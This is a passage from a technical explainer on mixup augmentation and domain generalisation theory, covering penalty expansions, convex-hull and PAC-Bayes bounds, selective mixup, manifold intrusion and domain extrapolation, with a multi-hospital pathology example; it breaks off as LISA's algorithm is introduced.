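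This calculation is the clearest mathematical argument for mixing across domains, but it also reveals a risk. The matrix depends only on the inputs, so if tumour tissue itself takes up more stain, R₂ penalises that useful signal along with the difference between the laboratories.

Choosing partners by domain also changes the ordinary loss. If every blend joins two hospitals picked at random from three, each hospital supplies a third of the kept labels, even one that collected only 5% of the patches. This resampling would have an effect even if no images were blended.

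### What the labels add

R₂ contains no label, so it treats same-class and different-class pairs alike. The labels appear in the errors in R₁ and R₃, and their effect is easiest to see on a single line between two patches.

If both patches contain tumour, both errors in R₁ are negative. A prediction with a constant slope between the patches rises towards one and falls towards the other, so the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel when the errors are equal. That leaves R₂, which is zero only when the slope is zero. Mixing same-class patches from different hospitals therefore encourages predictions that don't change with the stain.

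If the patch from A contains tumour and the patch from B is normal, the ordinary loss favours a steep drop in the prediction between them, because confident predictions on both patches lower the loss. R₁ and R₂ both penalise that drop. Minimising the sum gives a gentler slope, but the model still uses stain colour to tell the classes apart.

This matters when the hospitals have different proportions of tumour patches. If every patch from A contains tumour and every patch from B is normal, an ordinary linear regression of the label on stain colour, fitted to the two domains in the table, gives a slope of −0.20 per unit. Cross-domain mixup with α = 1 gives −0.17, so five sixths of the spurious correlation remains. If B had tumour patches, pairing them with tumour patches from A would teach the model that a change of stain does not change the label.

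*Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021), a method from fairness research, penalises this kind of slope directly so that a classifier makes similar predictions on average for two groups of people. It takes the model's derivative at points on the path between members of the two groups, projects it on the difference between the two people, and penalises the size of the average. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) gives two versions of the formula, one of which pairs only people with the same label. That version matches same-class, cross-domain mixing, except that the penalty covers points along the whole path. It also averages over pairs before taking the absolute value, so a rise for some pairs can offset a fall for others.

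### Several domains at once

The coin argument also works with Dirichlet weights. If we keep the label of domain s with probability λₛ, then over all draws we keep it with probability αₛ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. Conditioning on keeping it multiplies the density of the weights by λₛ, up to a constant. This turns Dirichlet(α) into Dirichlet(α + eₛ), where eₛ has a 1 in position s and zeros elsewhere. With α = (1, 1, 1), the kept patch has an average weight of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

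Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, proved this result and worked out the corresponding penalty terms for partners drawn from the pooled training data. Dir-mixup takes one example from each domain instead, which calls for a further calculation. If the slope and the factor p(1 − p) are again roughly constant across domains, averaging over the kept label gives

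R₂ ≈ ½p(1 − p) · Σ over pairs (s, t) of E[λₛλₜ] · gᵀ(Σₛ + Σₜ + δδᵀ)g

where δ is now the gap between the means of s and t. Only differences between pairs of domains appear, even though each blend contains all of them. The weight of a pair is E[λₛλₜ] = αₛαₜ/(α₀(α₀ + 1)), which takes these values for three hospitals:

| How the weights are drawn | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
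| One random pair of hospitals, Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| All three, Dirichlet(0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| One random pair of hospitals, Beta(1, 1) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| All three, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| All three, Dirichlet(0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| All three, Dirichlet(0.2, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.179 |

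At the same α, mixing three hospitals gives a penalty 1.5 to 1.75 times as strong as mixing pairs, but both penalties act in the same directions. Some of the difference between Dir-mixup and pairwise mixup in experiments may therefore come from this extra strength, which pairwise mixup would also get from a larger α.

The last two rows are the settings that Shu and colleagues used in DAML for the network that specialises in domain A. In meta-training, most of the smoothing is between A and the other two domains. In the meta-objective, 60% of the smoothing is between B and C.

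The expansion uses the model's slope and curvature at the real patches, so it does not cover the errors that only triples can penalize. In these cases, the model is right along the edges of the triangle but wrong in the middle, far from any real patch.

### A second derivation, with a target slope

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, reached a similar result independently by a different route. They call the larger of the two mixing weights θ, which lies between 1/2 and 1, and write θ̄ for its average. They then split each blend into a fixed part and a random part. The fixed part is the real example after shrinking towards the average of the data:

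x̃ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)

ỹᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ)

The random part is noise with mean zero that affects the input and the label together. At α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75, so each patch moves a quarter of the way to the average patch. With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, a tumour label of (1, 0) becomes (0.875, 0.125). At α = 0.2, θ̄ is about 0.90, so each patch moves only about a tenth of the way. Shrinking labels this way is called label smoothing, and it makes a model less confident.

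Carratino and colleagues then expanded the loss to second order around the shrunken points. Their main penalty is on the difference between the model's gradient and a target slope J, computed from the covariance of the noise in inputs and labels. In regression with squared error, J is the slope of a linear fit of the labels to the inputs, so the penalty pulls the gradient towards that slope rather than towards zero. J points from one class to the other when the partners' classes differ. If all partners have the same class, the labels don't vary, so J is zero and the penalty favours flat predictions.

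Their analysis also shows that vanilla mixup has no effect on linear regression with squared error. The same result follows from R₁, R₂ and R₃. If we write the loss as ½f² − yf and centre the inputs at zero, R₃ is zero, and R₁ and R₂ add up to −E[a] times the ordinary loss. Mixup then multiplies the loss by 1 − E[a], which is 2/3 at α = 1, so the same line minimises it. R₂ does penalise steep slopes, but R₁ cancels its effect. In the example with tumour patches only from A, vanilla mixup would leave the slope at −0.20.

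This changes when the loss includes a separate penalty on large coefficients, as in ridge regression. According to *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020), adding mixup examples to ridge regression shrinks the data term relative to that penalty, so mixup works like a stronger ridge penalty.

Carratino and colleagues concluded that, because a mixup model trains on shrunken inputs and labels, one should shrink each test input in the same way and stretch the output back. On ImageNet test images, with α = 0.5, this correction raised accuracy from 77.7% to 77.8% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.1 to 2.8 points. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 47.2% and the gap widened from 7.9 to 11.0 points. On corrupted CIFAR images, the correction did worse as the corruption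 grew stronger. Their theory covers only test data from the training distribution, so a team moving to a fourth hospital has little reason to apply the correction.

### Mixing hidden features

When the mixing happens at a hidden layer, the same expansion applies with that layer's features in place of the pixels. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021) derived the penalty terms for this case in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, and these terms contain the derivatives of the score with respect to those features. The penalty therefore acts directly on the part of the network above the mixing layer. The part below affects the loss only through the features it produces, and it can still turn a small change in stain into a large change in features.

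The covariances and the gap δ are now those of the features, so they change during training. A network can lower the penalty by making the upper layers smoother or by moving the hospitals' features closer together. As the features move closer, the weight on the gap shrinks. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that shifts the features of a single source domain towards the expected target, then blends them so that predictions change gradually from one region to the other.

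### How far the expansion can be trusted

The expansion approximates the loss close to the real patches, and it is accurate when the partner's weight is small or the score changes little between the two patches. Mixup with α = 1 uses every proportion equally often, and partners from another hospital can be far away, so the expansion can be inaccurate. The example with the two patches from A and B shows how large the error can be, since the exact mixup loss is easy to compute for a straight-line score. A second model with a steeper score gives a comparison.

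| Score at A and B | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss plus R₁ and R₂ | Exact mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0.127 | 0.426 | 0.512 |
| +4 and −4 | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.534 |

The exact mixup loss is lower for the gentler model, as the smoothness argument suggests, but the expansion gives the steeper model the lower loss. The steeper model is so confident on the real patches that its error and the factor p(1 − p) are close to zero there, which makes R₁ and R₂ small. Its mistakes lie between the patches, where it is overconfident on blends with mixed labels, and the expansion does not capture them. Mixup therefore constrains predictions between domains more strongly than its second-order approximation does.

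Numerical checks in three papers support the approximation, but none tested the harder case of separate domains with a wide gap between them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, and found that the exact and approximate mixup losses gave similar loss curves. Park and colleagues repeated the check with logistic regression on the same data, for mixup with Beta(1, 1) and for a variant of CutMix. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early image network, on CIFAR-10 with their version of the approximation. The loss and accuracy closely followed those of real mixup, although they had to drop the approximation's curvature term because it made training unstable.

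They also measured their penalty terms on trained networks. Networks trained with mixup had lower values than those trained with ERM, on either the original or the shrunken data. This is good evidence that mixup lowers the penalty in practice, but it doesn't show whether smoother models do better on new domains.

The penalty also covers only some directions. If no two training patches differ in some direction v, then d·v is zero for every pair, and R₂ does not penalize a slope along v. Training on three hospitals whose stains differ in hue but not in darkness would give no protection against a fourth with darker slides. Lim and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the mixed features, which adds another penalty on the squared slope. This penalty does not depend on the differences between training points, so it also covers directions in which the data don't vary. However, it is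 only as strong as the noise, and the noise is not based on how hospitals actually differ.

Another difficulty is that R₁ can be negative for a misclassified patch, and then a larger gradient lowers the loss. The term is usually positive for a correctly classified patch. For example, a tumour patch with a score of −1 in a ReLU network with centred inputs contributes about −0.24 to R₁ at α = 1. Zou and colleagues found that, in two networks training on CIFAR-10, the factor multiplying the gradient's size was negative for some images early in training.

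Their remedy, MixupE, adds the absolute value of an approximate version of R₁ to the mixup loss, so the extra term can never reward larger gradients. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points over mixup but needs one more pass of the unmixed images through the network. They also extended the expansion to derivatives of every order. An explicit penalty would need many of these higher derivatives to match mixup, and computing them takes a lot of computation. This helps explain why researchers keep using mixup itself instead of adding R₁, R₂ and R₃ to ERM.

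### Small attacks and new patches

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced mixup in 2017, found that it made networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. The expansion offers an explanation. For a small change of length η, the worst-case rise in the loss is, to first order, the size of the error times the length of the gradient times η. R₁ has almost the same form. If the average patch is zero and the model classifies patch xᵢ correctly, then for a linear model or a ReLU network without constant terms

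R₁ for patch i = E[a] · |pᵢ − yᵢ| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ · ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos(∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ)|

R₁ equals the first-order increase in loss from an attack of length E[a]·‖xᵢ‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the patch. R₂ similarly gives the second-order increase. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under attacks up to a certain length, so if the first is small, the second is too.

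The largest input change that the guarantee covers depends on the smallest cosine among the training examples. In an experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions, that cosine rose from about 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards. At α = 1, this protects every point against changes of up to about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Several points had cosines above 0.8, for which the limit is more than 25% of that length.

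The theorem explains robustness to small attacks, which tend to take a single step, as the fast gradient sign method does. This method moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues leave open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would protect against stronger attacks that take many steps. The theorem covers only short moves around the training patches, so it doesn't apply to a change of hospital, which moves every patch a long way in roughly the same direction.

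They also derived a bound on overfitting. For linear models such as logistic regression, they simplified the penalty to a multiple of the variance of the model's score over the training data. The bound on the difference between training and test loss then depends on the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. But the simplification divides each blend by its own λ, which makes the multiplier infinite for every α up to 1, the range most practitioners use. It also conflicts with the exact result for linear regression, in which vanilla mixup leaves the fitted line unchanged.

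The bound also assumes that training and test patches come from the same distribution, so it applies to new patients at the three original hospitals but not to patients at a fourth.

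## Theory of the unseen domain: when interpolation should help or fail

A model whose predictions change gradually between hospitals A, B and C can still fail at a fourth. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, point out that any fixed model does badly on some distribution, so every guarantee has to assume something about the test domain. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that however few models the learner chooses from, and however much data it has, some way of dividing the inputs into domains makes it fail for some target. The theorems about mixing and unseen domains are therefore all conditional, and how useful they are for the fourth hospital depends on whether real slides meet the conditions.

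### The convex-hull argument

Albuquerque and colleagues treat a domain as a distribution of images plus a rule that gives each image its correct label. They define the convex hull of three source domains as the set of all mixtures

π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + π₃P₃

with non-negative weights that sum to one. Each element of this hull is a whole distribution, such as "half hospital A's slides and half hospital B's".

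The H-divergence measures the distance between two domains, such as slides from two hospitals. For each yes/no classifier in a chosen set, we compare the share of slides it marks "yes" at each hospital, and the divergence is twice the largest difference. It is 0 when no classifier in the set can tell the hospitals apart and 2 when one of them separates the hospitals perfectly. If no two source domains are further apart than ε, then no two mixtures of them are either, because a classifier's "yes" rate on any mixture is a weighted average of its rates on the sources and so lies between the lowest and highest of those rates.

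From this, Albuquerque and colleagues derive a bound on the average loss R_U in the unseen domain:

R_U ≤ π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + π₃R₃ + γ + ε + label mismatch

R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the average losses in the source domains. The weights are those of the mixture closest to the unseen domain, and γ is the divergence between that mixture and the unseen domain. If the unseen domain lies in the hull, γ is zero. The last term measures how much the labelling rules disagree, and it is zero under covariate shift, the assumption that all domains share one labelling rule.

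When both assumptions hold, the bound is looser than necessary. The average loss on a mixture of domains is the weighted average of the losses on each domain, so R_U equals π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + π₃R₃, without ε. If the model's error rates at the three hospitals are 2%, 4% and 10%, its error on any mixture of them lies between 2% and 10%. This case is called subpopulation shift, and a model trained with ERM has the same guarantee as one trained with mixup. The bound adds information only for domains outside the hull, where γ is positive, and a team cannot measure γ without data from the new hospital.

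### A mixture of hospitals is not an average of images

Suppose each slide is described by one number, the darkness of its stain. Hospital A's slides average 0, hospital B's average 4, and the fourth hospital's average 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The new slides lie between the old ones, but combining slides from A and B in any proportion can't reproduce them, because the combined set contains light slides and dark slides with few in the middle.

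| Distribution | Stain darkness | Slides between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half A's slides, half B's | two clusters, around 0 and 4 | 16% |
| Mixup of A and B with λ = 0.5 | mean 2, standard deviation 0.71 | 84% |
| Displacement interpolation, halfway | mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 68% |
| Fourth hospital | mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 68% |

Displacement interpolation pairs the slides of one hospital with those of the other to minimize the total squared distance, then moves each slide part of the way to its match. Here it shifts each of A's slides by 2 and reproduces the fourth hospital exactly. In *Interpolation for Robust Learning*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use it between classes to make networks robust to small attacks. They note that mixup is the same operation with arbitrary partners instead of the best matches. Mixup's blends therefore reach the middle of the gap but vary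 less than real slides would.

The convex-hull bound is useless for the fourth hospital because the two kinds of "between" differ. With a rich enough set of classifiers, the divergence is 1.13 between this hospital and the nearest mixture of A and B, and 1.91 between A and B. These add up to more than 3, but the loss in the bound is at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Albuquerque and colleagues respond by training an encoder, a network that turns images into features, to make the source domains hard to tell apart while keeping class information.

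Later work also applies the hull assumption to features. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) assumes that the true distribution of features lies inside the hull of the source distributions, and calls domain generalisation unattainable otherwise. Its method aligns the sources so that the hull shrinks towards a point. A smaller hull contains fewer distributions, so this helps only if the fourth hospital's features move with the others, and nothing in the training data ensures that. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reuses the lemma and also assumes that the target lies inside the hull.

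*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) drops the requirement and adds the distance to the hull instead:

R_U ≤ π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + π₃R₃ + L · W

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance slides must move to turn the source mixture into the target. In the stain example it is about 1.2. L limits how quickly the loss can change as a slide moves. This form of the bound depends directly on smoothness, because moving the slides changes the loss little if the model is flat. Mixup flattens the model between hospitals, but L has to hold wherever the slides move.

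*MDGMIX* (2026) works with graph data and approximates an even mixture of all source domains by mixing subgraphs from regions where the domains are hard to distinguish. Its error bound still includes a term for mismatched labels between domains, and reducing that term requires a few labelled examples from the target domain.

The hull condition is the assumption in this line of work that real hospitals are most likely to violate. A new staining protocol produces slides that no reweighting of the old ones can reproduce. Learned features do not obviously fix this, because the source hospital can still be identified from the features of large pathology models.

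### The Gaussian model behind selective mixup

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, analysed a case in which whether mixup helps depends on which examples are paired. Their method, LISA, mixes either examples of the same class from different domains or examples of different classes from the same domain. It picks one of these two rules at random for each batch, with a probability that the user sets.

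The theory covers two classes and two domains, which form four groups. The inputs in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance in all four. The difference between the class means is the same vector in both domains. The two classes are equally common overall, as are the two domains, but each class occurs mostly in one domain. The model is linear and fitted by least squares, and Yao and colleagues evaluate it on the group where it performs worst.

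Suppose each patch has two measurements, one of its cells and one of its stain. Within a hospital, the means for tumour and normal patches differ by (2, 0), so class affects only the cell measurement. Within a class, the means for hospitals A and B differ by (0, 4), so the domain affects only the stain measurement. Both measurements have variance 1 within each class and hospital. Hospital A supplies 90% of the normal patches, and hospital B supplies 90% of the tumour patches.

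In the pooled data, the average stain is 0.4 for normal patches and 3.6 for tumour patches. The gap between the classes is (2, 3.2), and most of it comes from the hospital. With the label coded as 1 for tumour and 0 for normal, the covariances of the two measurements with the label are (0.5, 0.8). The measurements have variances 2 and 5 and covariance 1.6. Least squares multiplies the inverse of their covariance matrix by (0.5, 0.8), which gives the slope (0.164, 0.108). A darker stain therefore raises the tumour score, although the stain has no bearing on the disease.

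Vanilla mixup leaves this line unchanged, as it does in any least-squares regression, because it multiplies the measurements' covariance matrix and their covariances with the label by the same factor (2/3 at α = 1), which cancels in the slope.

Same-class, cross-domain mixing changes the slope because each blend combines a patch from A with a patch from B. Tumour and normal blends both have an average stain of 2, so the covariance of stain with the label is zero. At α = 1, the cell measurement has a variance of 1.67 and a covariance of 0.5 with the label. The slope is (0.3, 0), with no domain component.

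The table gives the result for several training methods, with α = 1 and unlimited data. The common groups are normal patches from A and tumour patches from B.

| Training data | Weight on cells | Weight on stain | Error, common groups | Error, rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patches (ERM) | 0.164 | 0.108 | 2.7% | 60.3% |
| Vanilla mixup | 0.164 | 0.108 | 2.7% | 60.3% |
| Cross-domain mixup, any class | 0.159 | 0.091 | 3.1% | 54.9% |
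| Same class, different domain | 0.300 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Different class, same domain | 0.167 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Real patches, all four groups equally often | 0.250 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Mixing across domains without regard to class does little here, because a partner from the other hospital usually also has the other class. Removing the stain also raises the error on data with the training proportions, from 8.4% of patches with ERM to 15.9% with selective mixing. The method in the last row also removes the domain component, but without blending anything. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for such problems, mentions a similar resampling explanation for LISA's experimental gains.

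Yao and colleagues proved that LISA has lower worst-group error than ERM and vanilla mixup, up to an error term that vanishes when the rarest groups have many more examples than the data have dimensions. The theorem requires the rare groups to be small and the spurious correlation to be strong, meaning that the direction that separates the classes in the pooled data must differ enough from the direction that separates them within a hospital. The theorem also caps the pooled gap between the classes, at most at about 1.63 standard deviations for any Beta(α, α) weights. The gap in the example is 3.77, so the example illustrates the mechanism but falls outside the theorem. Even the best cut between two Gaussian classes 1.63 standard deviations apart misclassifies 21% of cases, so the proof covers only fairly hard problems.

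A second theorem extends the comparison to an unseen domain with the same class gap and spread as the training domains, but adds a condition on where the new domain lies relative to the class gap and the pooled gap. The condition as published is so restrictive that, in the example, no hospital that differs from A and B only in its stain can meet it.

The error rates at such a hospital can still be calculated directly. If its average stain is 2, halfway between A and B, ERM misclassifies 20% of patches and same-class mixing misclassifies 16%. If its average stain is 8, far darker than any in training, ERM marks 99% of normal patches as tumour. Same-class mixing still misclassifies only 16% of patches, because a linear model with no weight on stain ignores it at every value. A deep network that learns to ignore stain between 0 and 4 may still depend on it at 8.

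The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the classes differ by the same amount at every hospital. If a scanner at the new hospital blurs the cells so that the tumour measurement averages 1 instead of 2, the model trained with same-class mixing misses half of the tumours. The team could not have foreseen this from A's and B's patches, whichever ones they mixed.

### When a blend lands on a real example

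Mixing can also produce a blend that coincides with a real example but has a different label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion. In their illustration, an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8, but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". They showed that a model cannot fit both labels, so it underfits.

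Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, proved that Mixup can make a model misclassify its training examples. They used three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. In a hospital setting, the numbers could stand for stain darkness, with a tumour patch from hospital A at 0, a normal patch from hospital B at 1 and a tumour patch from hospital C at 2.

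When α is very large, every blend is close to a half-and-half average. Random pairing produces nine equally likely ordered pairs, three of which have their midpoint at 1. One is the normal patch paired with itself, labelled normal, and the other two are the two orderings of the tumour patches, labelled tumour. Two thirds of the training labels at the normal patch are therefore tumour. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three points and recorded its probability for the outer class.

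| α | At point 0 | At point 1 (true class: the other one) | At point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At α = 1, the network still classifies all three points correctly, but even that mild setting fails on some similar data sets. Allowing only same-class partners from different hospitals would not help, since the harmful blend joins tumour patches from A and C. Mixing such pairs removed the spurious correlation in the Gaussian example, where the domain and the class acted separately, but here the meaning of a stain value changes from one hospital to the next.

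Mixup avoids the failure if no training example lies on a straight line between an example of another class and any third example. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, on finite data sets with this property, the best mixup classifier labels every training example correctly. They checked the property approximately on image data by measuring the distance from blends to real images of classes other than the two mixed. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, and a deep network can change its output over much shorter distances. Consistent with this, a ResNet-18 trained with α = 1024, so almost entirely on even averages, came within 1% of ERM's accuracy on the real training images.

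These results count against the earlier view of Guo and colleagues that collisions explain why large values of α hurt on such benchmarks. Exact collisions seem to be rare in high-dimensional pixel space. The evidence for this is weaker for blends of hidden features, where a network may compress images into a few directions, and for data from several domains, because the distance checks covered neither case.

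*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes mixing only nearby examples, which makes a blend less likely to land in a region that belongs to another class. When the domains are hospitals, this removes many of the pairs that would connect them, since examples from different hospitals tend to be far apart. For domain generalisation, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *FIXED* that vanilla mixup blends domain and class information indiscriminately and creates noisy points near class boundaries. Their method first learns features that vary little between domains, then mixes those features and widens the margin between classes.

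In other settings mixup neither helps nor hurts. Chidambaram and colleagues also studied linear classifiers on Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples, and showed that with high probability the best mixup classifier points in the same direction as the ERM classifier. With 100 examples, their condition requires about 4,700 dimensions. This extends the no-effect result for least squares to cross-entropy, though only for inputs that lack the structure of real images.

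### Learning features that are rare in training

Mixup can also change which features a network learns. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) blended CIFAR-10 images with one weight and their labels with another, such as 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy improved over ERM about as much as with matching weights, and in some configurations more. This casts doubt on the usual account of mixup, because mismatched weights should have spoiled the gain if it came only from teaching the network to interpolate linearly between examples.

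The theory uses artificial images made of tiles. One tile contains the feature that identifies the class. In most images this is a common feature of the class, such as a cow's brown coat, and in a small fraction ρ it is a rare one, such as a black coat. Some of the other tiles contain faint copies of common features from either class, and the rest contain random noise. With n training images, ρ is of the order of n^(−3/4), so 10,000 images would include roughly ten with a rare feature.

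A two-layer network trained with ERM first learns the common features, because nearly every image contributes to them. It then fits the few rare images by memorising their random noise, which is faster than learning the rare feature. Training error reaches zero, but the memorised noise is useless on new rare images, where faint copies of common features push the prediction towards either class. Zou, Cao and colleagues proved that the test error is at least ρ/2.01, where ρ is the proportion of rare images, so the network gets about half of them wrong.

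With mixup, some blends contain a class's common and rare features in the same tile. The gradient that strengthens the network's response to the common feature then also strengthens its response to the rare one, so the network learns the rare feature before it memorises the noise. At some point during training, the test error is close to zero. The benefit arises early and remains if mixup is switched off after a while. In experiments by Zou, Cao and colleagues, early-stopped mixup did as well as standard mixup or better.

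The test images in this theorem come from the training distribution, so any conclusion about shifts is an extrapolation. Subpopulation shift requires little extrapolation. If half of the test images contain a rare feature, ERM's error rises to about 25%, while the mixup model's error stays near zero. More extrapolation is needed for a new hospital, where mixup should help if most tumours show a pattern that also appears in a few training patches. If no training patch shows the pattern, mixup has no rare feature to strengthen.

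The theorem is also relevant to the choice of mixing partners, although nobody has proved a version for it. Suppose the rare pattern occurs mainly in a hospital that supplies 5% of the patches. A random pair joins that hospital to one of the others 9.5% of the time. If each blend instead combines two of three hospitals chosen at random, that hospital is included 67% of the time. Cross-domain mixing would then create many more blends of common and rare features, but some of this effect comes from resampling the small hospital's patches more often.

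The theoretical model assumes that features are perpendicular to one another and that each one reliably indicates its class. Both assumptions look fragile. In real training data, a common "feature" of a class can be the stain used by the hospital that sends most of that class's cases. Mixup may then help the network learn the cells in addition to the stain, but the proof doesn't show that the network stops using the stain.

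### Unseen domains outside the hull

Everything so far concerns the space between the source domains, apart from the linear model's accidental success at a stain of 8. In *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, Cao and Chen (2024) deliberately tried to go beyond that space. Their method, EDM, generates artificial domains outside the sources and then mixes them.

They motivate it with a bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the average error of models drawn from a probability distribution. The training domains are independent draws from a larger population of domains, called the environment. Simplified, the bound is

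test error ≤ average training error + √[(L₀W + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1))] + a term for the examples within each domain

N is the number of source domains, W measures the gap between the environments behind the training and test domains, L₀ is a constant, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The last term shrinks as each domain gets more data. The middle term shrinks only with more domains, which is the argument for generating new ones.

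The bound is uninformative for the three hospitals. At N = 3 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is 1.01 even if W is zero, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 460 hospitals. Artificial domains don't count towards that number, because they are functions of the same three hospitals and the theorem requires independent draws. The bound supports collecting more hospitals, but it does not show that extrapolating from three has a similar effect.

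*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) also separates the error caused by having few samples from the error caused by having few domains. Its bound has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the space of distributions. Bounds such as EDM's leave out this curvature.

The reverse-mixing step works as follows. Treat a source domain Dₙ as though it were already a blend of an unknown outer domain Eₙ and the other sources:

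Dₙ = λₙEₙ + Σ λᵢDᵢ

where the sum runs over the other sources. Solving for the outer domain gives

Eₙ = Dₙ/λₙ − Σ (λᵢ/λₙ)Dᵢ

EDM applies this formula to the mean and variance of each colour channel instead of to whole images. If hospital A has average stain 0, hospital B has average stain 4, and λₙ is 0.8, then B's outer domain has mean 4/0.8 − 0.25 × 0 = 5 and A's has mean 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1. The range grows from [0, 4] to [−1, 5]. At λₙ = 0.5 it would grow to [−4, 8], so smaller weights push the new domains much further out.

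EDM then mixes the outer domains with Dirichlet weights, as Dir-mixup does with real examples, to get a new mean and variance, and rescales each training image to match them. The image keeps its class label, and the network trains on both the real and rescaled versions. The method never overlays two images, so it avoids the double-exposure effect of ordinary mixup.

Cao and Chen used ResNet-18 and added EDM to four training methods: ERM; mixup; DANN, which trains features to keep a second network from identifying the domain; and SAGM, which perturbs the model's weights during training. They also tested a version that only interpolates between domain statistics. The figures are average accuracy (%) on the unseen domain.

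| Method | PACS: alone | PACS: interpolation | PACS: full EDM | Office-Home: alone | Office-Home: interpolation | Office-Home: full EDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| DANN | 83.6 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Mixup | 82.3 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| SAGM | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.0 |

Full EDM improved every average, adding 0.2 to 0.8 points on the much larger DomainNet. Adding extrapolation to interpolation raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points on PACS and 0.04 to 0.7 on Office-Home. Differences of this size can easily come from variation between training runs.

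The headline improvement of 5.73 points is for DANN on the sketches in PACS, where accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.7%. Interpolation alone raised it to 81.6%. Extrapolation supplied only about a fifth of the gain, even though one would expect it to matter most for sketches, which look least like the other domains. In the open-domain tests, adding EDM to DAML raised accuracy from 65.5% to 70.8% on PACS and from 56.5% to 59.6% on Office-Home, and interpolation again accounted for most of the increase.

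EDM assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones in channel means and variances, and in roughly the same directions as the old ones differ from each other. A darker stain fits this assumption fairly well, but a scanner that blurs the tissue or a patient group with different tumours does not. EDM also assumes that changing these statistics leaves the label correct, which becomes doubtful when small weights produce extreme colours.

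Methods that extrapolate generally have difficulty choosing how far to go. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists its main limitation as the large variance that extrapolated data cause, because its method cannot steer these data towards the region where the new domain lies.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a model learning a physical function from examples can extrapolate stably when the function is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness under which a function's behaviour in one region determines its behaviour elsewhere. The smoother the function, the further the model can extrapolate beyond its training region. Mixup's smoothness penalty is far weaker, since a model can be flat between the training examples and change abruptly just outside them. A hospital's effect on its slides is also likely to include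 abrupt changes, such as a new scanner or a different stain supplier, that no smooth function of the old data would predict.

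## Controlled experiments: which pairs to mix, and how much is resampling

Even between training domains, the effect of mixup depends on which examples are paired. In the Gaussian example, mixing patches of the same class from different hospitals stopped the model from using the stain, but so did sampling all four groups equally often without mixing. Gains on real data may likewise come from the mixing itself or only from the choice of examples to mix.

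### LISA's pairing rules and algorithm

Yao and colleagues combined two seemingly opposite pairing rules in LISA. The same-class rule mixes a tumour patch from hospital A with one from hospital B, which varies the stain but keeps the label fixed. The same-domain rule instead mixes it with a normal patch from hospital A, so the label varies within one laboratory.

One training step goes as follows.

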